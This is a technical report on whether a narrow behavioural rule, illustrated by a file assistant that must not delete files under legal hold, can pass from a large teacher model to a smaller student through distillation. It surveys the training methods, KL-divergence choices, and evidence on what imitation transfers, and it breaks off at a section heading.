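# Passing a narrow behavioural constraint to a smaller model by distillation or imitation

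## How a small model is trained to copy a larger one

Distillation is training one neural network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. In language modelling the teacher is usually larger, and developers use distillation mainly to get a model that costs less to run but keeps much of the teacher's ability. They can also use it to pass on a particular way of behaving. This report is about whether a student can take on one specific restriction from its teacher without otherwise changing.

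A company might run a small language model on staff laptops to search, move and delete files on request. Suppose the company is being sued, and its lawyers have put some files under legal hold, which means they must be preserved as possible evidence. Those files are marked "hold: active" in the listings that the model reads. An employee asks the model to clear out a folder of forty old invoices, one of which is under an active hold. The model should delete the other thirty-nine and tell the employee why it kept that one. If it deletes all forty, it destroys possible evidence. If it refuses the whole request, or keeps an invoice whose hold the lawyers have lifted, it fails to do its job.

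Suppose a larger model handles all these cases correctly, while the small one is good enough in other respects but deletes whatever the user names. Training the small model on the larger one's behaviour might pass on the rule. It might also change nothing, make the small model avoid deleting files in general, or pass on the rule but make the small model worse at writing code.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives several reasons to use small models: privacy and security on the user's own device, easier updating and lower running costs. Developers also use small models as checkers, which read a larger model's proposed action and approve or block it. If a checker learns a rule too weakly or too broadly, the error affects every request it handles. Developers disagree about whether a larger model's safeguards survive when a smaller model is trained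 to copy it.

### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it:

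$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it. The legal hold depends on the model's predictions at a few positions in the text. Where the model must begin either a delete command or an explanation, it gives the command some probability. Training has to move that probability away from the command for the held invoice and leave it unchanged for other invoices.

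Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. An algorithm computes a loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target, and then shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and their shared inner dimension is the rank. An adapter trains fewer weights but can perform worse. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a teacher's maths solutions, an adapter of rank 32 trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on AIME 2024, a competition-maths test. After on-policy distillation, the gap was 6%.

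### Three ways to train the student

Sampled-text distillation needs nothing from the teacher except its answers. A developer collects prompts, here requests to delete files of which some are under hold, has the teacher answer them, and stores the pairs. The student then reads each pair, and at every position the algorithm looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. With $p_S$ for the student's probabilities, the loss is

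$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \text{ written by the teacher.}$$

The update raises the probability of each of those tokens, and it pushes hardest on those to which the student had given a low probability. If the teacher's answer begins "I can't delete this one", the student learns to produce those words there, but not how close the teacher came to issuing the command instead. Training on the teacher's text alone is the common form in practice because a teacher's full probabilities are often impractical or impossible to get, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning beyond Teacher*.

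Probability distillation uses the same kind of text but a richer target. At each position the algorithm takes the teacher's probability $p_T$ for every token in the vocabulary and compares the two distributions by their KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_{t} \sum_{a} p_T(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(a \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

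The inner sum runs over all tokens $a$. From a single position, the student can now learn that the teacher gave the delete command a probability of, say, one in ten thousand, and how it divided the remainder among different ways of declining. Sampled-text distillation would reach the same result with enough sampled answers, since each is a random draw from the same probabilities, but the training signal is noisier. Using the full probabilities requires more access to the teacher, because the developer must be able to run it and read its scores. The two models must also share a vocabulary.

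On-policy distillation changes who writes the text. The student answers the prompt, mistakes included. The teacher reads that answer and computes, at each position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. The algorithm compares the two distributions, updates the student, and the updated student writes fresh answers. The usual loss is

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \sum_{t} \sum_{a} p_S(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_S(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(a \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

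where the expectation is over answers that the student writes. Many implementations skip the inner sum and score only the token the student chose, at a cost of $\log p_S(y_t) - \log p_T(y_t)$. Suppose the student begins to delete the held invoice with probability 0.5 where the teacher's probability is 0.0001. That token costs about 8.5 nats. On the other thirty-nine invoices both models issue the command with similar probability, the cost is close to zero, and there is little to correct.

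The penalty also tends to fall where an error starts. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student answers a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic. The scores from a much larger teacher penalise the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but the wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from what the student had already written.

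The student trains on its own text because errors compound. A student that has only read good answers has no practice in continuing from a bad start. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that, in the worst case, an imitator with a small error rate $\epsilon$ at each step can accumulate a total error that grows as $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. A student that starts issuing delete commands before it has read the hold markers is in a situation that never appears in the teacher's answers, and on-policy distillation gives it a correction there.

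When on-policy training scores only the token the student chose, the student learns that the token was bad but not what to write instead. Song and Zheng explain that it also gets little direct correction towards a better token if it gives that token almost no probability. For example, a student that never declines a deletion will rarely produce a refusal for the teacher to reward. This is one reason to combine on-policy training with training on the teacher's text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on text from the teachers first, and on-policy afterwards. Another remedy is to compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's engineers do this because the one-token estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable.

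### Forward and reverse KL

Probability distillation minimises forward KL, which weights the difference between the two models' log-probabilities by the teacher's probabilities, while on-policy distillation minimises reverse KL, which weights it by the student's. Both losses are zero if the two distributions are identical, but otherwise they can rank the same students in opposite orders.

Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens at the moment when the model must respond to the request for the held invoice. "No" opens a bare refusal, "Held" opens an explanation that the file is under hold, and "Delete" opens the command. The teacher mostly declines, in one of two ways. Compare two imperfect students:

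| | "No" | "Held" | "Delete" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Spread-out student | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Concentrated student | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student. The concentrated student gives "Held" a probability of only 0.04, against the teacher's 0.39, and that term alone adds $0.39 \ln(0.39/0.04) \approx 0.89$ to its divergence. The spread-out student's 0.25 on "Delete" has little effect, because forward KL weights that term by the teacher's probability, which is only 0.01. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student, because it weights each term by the student's own probability. The spread-out student's "Delete" term is then $0.25 \ln(0.25/0.01) \approx 0.80$, while the concentrated student is not penalised for nearly dropping "Held". Forward KL thus pushes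 a student to cover everything the teacher does, while reverse KL allows it to concentrate on what the teacher rates highest. In this example, choosing the student with the lower forward KL would give one that starts destroying evidence one time in four, and choosing by reverse KL would give one that keeps the file but seldom explains why.

In the example, the student has to choose between two bad copies of the teacher. If it could set the three probabilities freely, it would match the teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two measures push the student in the same direction when it is already close to the teacher, so the choice of measure matters only when the student cannot represent the teacher's behaviour or starts far from it. A small student often cannot represent that behaviour, because it has to use the same weights for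 a huge number of contexts.

In that regime they prove that, at an optimum of forward KL, the student's average entropy (a measure of how spread out its distribution is) equals the teacher's entropy plus the remaining KL divergence. An imperfect copy is therefore more spread out than the teacher. Ordinary training on text is a special case of forward KL, and Zucchet and Linderman conclude from their tests that pretrained models tend to leak probability onto continuations outside the data. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but in their simulations it raises entropy when the task is hard enough.

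They also distilled larger Qwen3 models into one of 0.6 billion parameters on maths problems, testing each of the two measures with each of the two sources of text. For every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Changing the source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller. When a rule forbids an action, the wider spread under forward KL could plausibly give that action some probability. On a maths problem, the extra probability may go to harmless rewordings, and they did not check whether any of it went to an action that the teacher avoids.

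The source of the training text and the direction of the KL divergence are separate settings, and developers combine them in different ways. In *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026), for example, the teacher is an 8-billion-parameter model and the student is a compressed version of it. The student writes the solutions used for training, the loss is forward KL alone, and only rank-32 LoRA adapters are updated. The solutions are collected once and reused for two passes of training, which saves computation, but as the student changes, they become less representative of what it would write.

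### From soft targets to on-policy training

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times its chance of being a carrot. Since such small probabilities barely affect the loss, they divided the logits by a temperature above one, which flattens the distribution so that the ratios between these probabilities influence training. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors, but only 74 when it also learned to match the softened probabilities of a large network, which made 67.

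They then removed every 3 from the student's training set. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 test 3s, but only 14 after they raised a single number, its bias towards answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, but its bias towards that answer was much too low. A student could similarly learn the pattern for a rule that seldom applies but have the wrong threshold for applying it.

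Kim and Rush extended distillation from single labels to whole sentences in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). As *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes it, they trained a large translation model, had it translate the source sentences, and trained a small model on the resulting pairs. This improved English-German translation by up to 4 points on BLEU, a standard score of overlap with human translations. The method was effectively sampled-text distillation, and from 2023 developers used it to train models on the answers of commercial chatbots, which anyone can collect. Alpaca, an early model of this kind, learned to follow instructions from a larger model's text. Critics soon found that students could pick up a chatbot's style and confidence without its accuracy.

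Agarwal and colleagues introduced on-policy distillation for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). It became common practice after the Qwen team reported how much compute it used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised an 8-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised the same student's score from 55.0 to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose developers use it. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and DeepSeek-V4 use it to merge several specialist teachers into one student, more than ten of them in DeepSeek's case. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports gains for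 smaller students too. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on text and 65.4% after on-policy distillation, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 6.5% and 17.5%.

Nearly all these numbers measure ability. Two results are closer to passing on a single behaviour. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a post about a training framework, reports that on-policy distillation passed a teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly to a student while preserving the student's performance. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of internal documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as teacher then brought instruction-following back to 83%, and the knowledge score rose to 41%. However,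 a student should reason briefly and follow instructions almost everywhere, whereas the hold rule should change what it does with one invoice in forty.

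## What imitation passes on: style and knowledge

If a student learned only style from a teacher's answers, it could hardly learn a rule that matters for one invoice in forty. In 2023, some developers reported that small models trained on ChatGPT's text nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and concluded that the students had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge or skill. Larger and better-chosen training sets have since passed on a good deal of capability, so this finding applies to the students and data of 2023 and is not a general limit on imitation.

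### Students of ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues started with a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and two pretrained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. These models could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. The researchers trained them on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, a site where users shared their chats. This was sampled-text distillation on a broad mix of prompts.

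About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on the benchmarks MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions answerable from Wikipedia), the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT text did not raise these scores, but starting from a larger base model did.

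One pair of answers shows how both results could be true. The prompt asked how one type of reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the best student each wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, and the student's was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues measured the resemblance by comparing a LLaMA student's answers with ChatGPT's after different amounts of training. For a ceiling, they compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt with each other:

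| | Before training | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

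The student had fully picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, but was still getting better at using lists at 150 million. ChatGPT sounds authoritative in nearly every answer but uses lists only for some questions, so a student has to learn when to use one. Perhaps even a stylistic habit takes more data to copy if it depends on a condition.

Targeted training improved scores on Natural Questions, while training on the broad mix of chats lowered them. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few sample items from Natural Questions, had it write 6,000 similar questions with short answers, and trained new students on those alone. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 before any training, 10 after the broad mix and 22 after the targeted set. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20, 15 and 27. ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted set closed about a third of the gap for the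 smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one.

Some of this change may reflect style. The benchmark gives credit only for answers that match the reference exactly. The targeted examples had answers of a few words, while ChatGPT usually writes paragraphs, so a student that has learned to write like ChatGPT may lose marks on facts it knows. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between conversational training text and the tests. They attribute the lack of progress elsewhere to scale, because their training data were about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, and they think fine-tuning on so little text mainly helps a model draw on what it already knows. They add that training on answers beyond the student's knowledge may teach it to guess.

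A less noticed result is that the students learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic text and to decline some requests. The students' base models had no such training, yet the more of ChatGPT's answers they saw, the less toxic their output became on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. Nobody had selected refusals for the training set, so the students presumably learned from those that happened to be in the shared chats. However, toxicity was measured as an average score, which falls when a student declines the right prompts and also when it declines far too many. The result is therefore good evidence that a student can learn to decline from a teacher's text, but weak evidence that it learns the teacher's limits on when to do so.

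### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same year, Zhou and colleagues trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and found that it followed instructions well. They therefore proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, would then mostly teach it which format to use with users. If so, a teacher's answers could change how a student presents its abilities but could not add to them.

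Comparisons of individual tokens seemed to support the hypothesis. Researchers can give a base model and its aligned version the same text and see where their most likely next tokens differ. Lin and colleagues found that alignment mostly changes stylistic tokens, and that a prompt with a few well-styled examples can improve a base model without any training, as Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*.

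Chen and colleagues went on to measure how much of alignment is superficial in this sense. The last layer of a language model multiplies its internal state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits. They took LLaMA-2 base models, froze everything before that layer, and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the matrix:

$$\text{logits} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

The loss was the KL divergence from the aligned version of the same model. This is probability distillation in which the student can change how it turns its internal state into words but not how it computes that state. The base models with the corrected layer exactly matched the aligned ones on tests of toxic and harmful output. On average, they gained 58% of what alignment had added on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 78% on a test of truthfulness.

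One maths problem asks for the total cost of 3 dozen doughnuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model adds the three prices and answers \$203. With the corrected layer, it sets out the solution as the aligned model does and correctly gets \$204, \$160 and \$330, but then adds them up to \$894 instead of \$694. The corrected layer taught it how to lay out the problem but did not make its arithmetic reliable.

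The base and aligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and the corrected layer removed nearly all of the difference there. A refusal is usually clear from its opening words, which may be why refusing was so easy to pass on. However, learning a helpful style did not teach the model to refuse. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on the LIMA examples instead, its harm score on dangerous requests rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while the aligned model scored 1.00. The LIMA-trained model had apparently learned to answer like an assistant, even when the request was dangerous.

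### Evidence against the strong form

The strong form of the hypothesis also implies that a model needs only a few examples to reach its best performance on a task. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Most of the examples came from existing datasets rather than a single teacher, but the student learns from them in the same way as in sampled-text distillation.

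They had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors continued to fall up to the largest training sets. Accuracy $P$ grew roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 4, for instance, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy. That cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it held over the range they tested.

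They also compared two students, each trained on 1,000 examples. The one trained on LIMA's general examples solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the one trained on maths examples solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, asked to judge which answers were better, preferred the LIMA student's 84.4% of the time and the maths student's 0.24% of the time. Like the crowd workers, it favoured the conversational style. Developers who check a distilled model only by reading its answers, or by having another model read them, can therefore be badly wrong about what it has learned.

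Raghavendra and colleagues also collected 100 news events too recent for Llama-3 8B to have seen in pretraining, and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each. Its accuracy on follow-up questions that required a second step, such as who the father of the year's most-streamed artist is, rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy first trained on multi-step questions that contained no recent facts, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge, and a model that already reasons better can make more use of the new facts.

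Part of the dispute is about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they ask for the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

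$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or LoRA adapter it contains, but not the model itself. The hypothesis is that many tasks that need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the pretrained OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. Gaining the last few points can take a much longer program. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After the usual post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, although that post-training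 included GSM8K's training problems.

This definition partly answers the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that top performance takes a lot of data, but a short program could still reach a somewhat lower target. Chen and colleagues treated whatever the output layer could not learn as deep knowledge, but other ways of adapting the model reached higher scores with shorter programs. Still, Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for the change to count as superficial. Their definition replaces a yes-or-no question with a measurable program length, which depends on the model and the standard it has to meet. By this measure, a rule could need a short program in one student and a long one in another, and a shorter program for 90% reliability than for 99.9%.

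### Capability through reasoning traces

The clearest evidence that imitation can pass on more than style came from reasoning models, which write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Once developers could collect traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1, they could train students on every intermediate step of a solution, little of which appears in an ordinary chat answer.

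DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, against 79.8% for R1. The same base model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's traces.

Guha, Marten and colleagues built an open version of this method and tested its parts in more than a thousand experiments, as Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenThoughts*. They had QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, solve problems in maths, code and science, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1.2 million of its solutions. The student's average over twelve tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, did something similar for agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.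 They trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded runs of a teacher called GLM-4.7, and its average over seven tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. The gains were uneven:

| Student | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning traces | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| | LiveCodeBench, later problems (programming) | 16.3% | 51.7% |
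| | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (expert questions) | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, agent runs | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| | Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 28.9% | 32.4% |

These changes are much larger than any Gudibande and colleagues saw on benchmarks. But the 7-billion-parameter student did not improve on Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions depend on specialist facts. Traces full of worked problems can teach a student to use what it knows, but they are a poor source of facts that the problems never mention. In some cases, however, benchmark knowledge has passed through seemingly unrelated data.

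### Coverage, base model and teacher

To compare teachers, Guha and colleagues also trained the student on one subject at a time, with 31,600 solutions each time. Before this training, the student averaged about 46% on maths tests and 17% on programming tests. Maths solutions from QwQ-32B raised its maths average to 71.6% but lowered its programming average to 10.9%. Programming solutions raised both averages, to 58.7% on maths and 29.5% on programming. A developer who wants to add only one behaviour to a model likewise risks changing others.

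Agents depend even more on coverage. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks by training an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 recorded runs from each. The student trained on synthetic software-repair tasks scored 32.3% on a software-repair test and 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The one trained on questions from a forum about computer use scored 13.3% and 10.9%. The one trained on the lowest-ranked source scored 0% and 0.4%, down from 5.3% and 1.5% before training. When they enlarged their final dataset by recording more runs of the same tasks, the gains stopped between 31,600 and 100,000 runs. Performance rose again when they had a model reword some of the tasks in many ways without changing the underlying problems.

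The amount of data a student needs depends on what it can already do. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen2.5 models trained on just 1,000 curated traces with DeepSeek's students, which trained on far more. On MATH, whose competition problems are easier than AIME's, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 42.6% with the small set and 81.8% with the large one. At 32 billion parameters the scores were much closer, at 87.0% and 91.4%. On AIME, the small set was not enough at any model size, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 36.7%, against 83.3% with the large set. The comparison is imperfect because the starting models sometimes differed. For example, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student started from a model already specialised in maths. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so scores for the same model vary between test runs.

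A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues tried, but it produced the weakest students. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 outperforms it on several of the target tests. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that students trained on 100,000 traces from its own reasoning model beat students trained on 800,000 of R1's, and attributes this to the way its model divides its reasoning into steps. The teacher's text evidently has to be something the student can learn from, as well as correct.

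Correctness may even matter less than one would expect. Guha and colleagues found that removing wrong solutions from the training data gave no significant improvement. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*. They used on-policy distillation to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student separately from each of two teachers, on 7,000 maths problems that both teachers had got wrong. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher that had received additional reinforcement learning in maths, the student's average on six maths tests rose from 13.0% to 26.7%. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter teacher, it reached only 14.2%. Both results were almost the same when the student trained on 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved. The student clearly gained something other than correct answers, although the sorting relied on one attempt per problem,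 so the teachers may have been able to solve some of the "wrong" ones.

Yang and colleagues think the student learned where in a solution to keep several options open. They computed the entropy of the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities at each position in the student's solutions. In the runs where the student improved, the two entropy sequences came to rise and fall together, while in the other runs they matched well from the start and changed little. They then gave one teacher the entropy pattern of another while preserving the first teacher's preferences among tokens. The pattern of a successful teacher was enough by itself to improve the student. This is a way of working that a student can apply to new problems, rather than style in the sense of tone and layout or knowledge of facts.

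AI companies seem convinced that a student model can gain capability from a teacher's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, targeting reasoning, tool use and coding. Three US agencies have since alleged that Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, more than ten times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Neither account measures how much any student gained, and Anthropic has a commercial interest. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown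 rivals*, reaches the more modest conclusion that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do but can keep selected skills in a smaller one.

Anthropic also expects that models distilled in this way will probably lack Claude's safeguards, whereas Gudibande and colleagues found that their students inherited ChatGPT's tendency to abstain. Both can be right because the prompts differed. The public chats of 2023 covered a broad range of requests, presumably including some that ChatGPT declined. Claude would rarely refuse prompts chosen to extract coding and tool use, so a student's training data would contain few refusals.

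This evidence suggests that what passes from teacher to student depends on what the training data cover and what the base model can already do. The student picks up tone quickly because every answer shows it and any pretrained model can produce it. Learning competition maths takes many worked solutions, and a small model needs more of them than a large one. In the file assistant example, training on ordinary conversations with a teacher that respects legal holds would pass on the teacher's manner. It could pass on the hold rule only if some of the conversations involved held files and the small model could already find "hold: active" in a listing and connect it with the file it was about to delete.

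## How a constraint differs from style and from knowledge

The hold rule has a condition, the set $C$ of inputs to which it applies, and a prohibition, the set $F$ of outputs it forbids on those inputs. For the file assistant, $C$ contains every request that covers a file marked "hold: active", and $F$ contains every response that deletes such a file. Any behavioural constraint takes this form. The model may do whatever it did before on inputs outside $C$, and may give any response not in $F$ on inputs inside it.

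### The smallest change that enforces a rule

Let $a(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to input $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the total probability that it gives to forbidden responses. The ideal constrained model $g$ matches the original outside $C$. Inside $C$ it drops the forbidden responses and scales up all the others by the same factor, so that they sum to one again:

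$$g(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} a(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \notin C \\ a(y \mid x) \,/\, (1 - p(x)) & \text{if } x \in C \text{ and } y \notin F \\ 0 & \text{if } x \in C \text{ and } y \in F \end{cases}$$

Since the factor is the same for every permitted response, their relative probabilities do not change. If the original model was three times as likely to ask the user a question as to explain the hold, so is $g$.

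Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, take this model as their target. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, arrive at the same one by looking for the smallest update that stops a model from producing unwanted text. Among all models that obey the rule, $g$ is the closest to the original in KL divergence. To see why, take any model $q$ that never gives a forbidden response. For every response that $q$ can give to an input in $C$, $a$ equals $(1-p)\,g$, so

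$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{(1-p)\, g(y)} = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, g) - \ln(1-p)$$

The divergence from $q$ to $g$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Of all the distributions that obey the rule, $g$ therefore has the smallest divergence to the original, which is $-\ln(1-p)$ nats on an input in $C$ and zero elsewhere. The divergence has to be computed in this direction because the reverse, from the original to $g$, is infinite on inputs in $C$, where the original gives some probability to responses that $g$ never gives.

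If the original deletes the held file 90% of the time, the change produces a divergence of $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ nats on that request. If it does so 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.01 nats. If one request in a hundred falls in $C$, the 2.30 nats average out to 0.023 per response. A student that refuses every deletion diverges much further. Suppose a fifth of all requests ask for a deletion, and the original refuses an ordinary one 1% of the time. This student then diverges by $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ nats on each ordinary deletion request, or about 0.9 per response on average, nearly forty times as much.

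A student that copies a teacher also usually moves further than $g$. If the teacher $t$ never breaks the rule, it can stand in for $q$ above, and the student moves an extra $\text{KL}(t \,\|\, g)$ because it declines in the teacher's way instead of its own. This extra change can be worthwhile. If the original deletes the file 99.99% of the time, $g$ consists of whatever it did in the other 0.01% of cases, which might be a garbled command or a silent omission. A developer would rather have the teacher's explanation there, and the student's old behaviour everywhere else.

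Training can approach $g$ but not reach it. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, fine-tuning cannot fully remove any response that the original could give. They also prove that, unless P = NP, some rules have an ideal model that no efficient token-by-token model can match exactly. Their remedy is to train an approximation, check each response, and sample again until one passes. Their analysis also limits how often an imperfect student $s$ breaks the rule on an input in $C$:

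$$\text{violation rate} \le 1 - e^{-\text{KL}(g \,\|\, s)}$$

A student within 0.05 nats of the ideal on such an input breaks the rule at most 4.9% of the time. To guarantee a rate below 0.1% this way, the divergence over the whole response must be below about 0.001 nats.

Obeying the rule with the least disturbance means changing course several words before the forbidden act, so it is not enough to block the forbidden command when the model is about to write it. Suppose the original opens half its responses with "Deleting" and half with "Checking". After "Deleting" it deletes the held invoice nine times in ten, and after "Checking" it never does. Forbidden responses then have a total probability of 0.45, so $g$ opens with "Deleting" only $0.05 / 0.55$, or 9%, of the time. A filter that blocks only the command would leave that opening at 50% and push the model into continuations that it had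 seldom chosen.

### Recognising, holding back and leaving the rest alone

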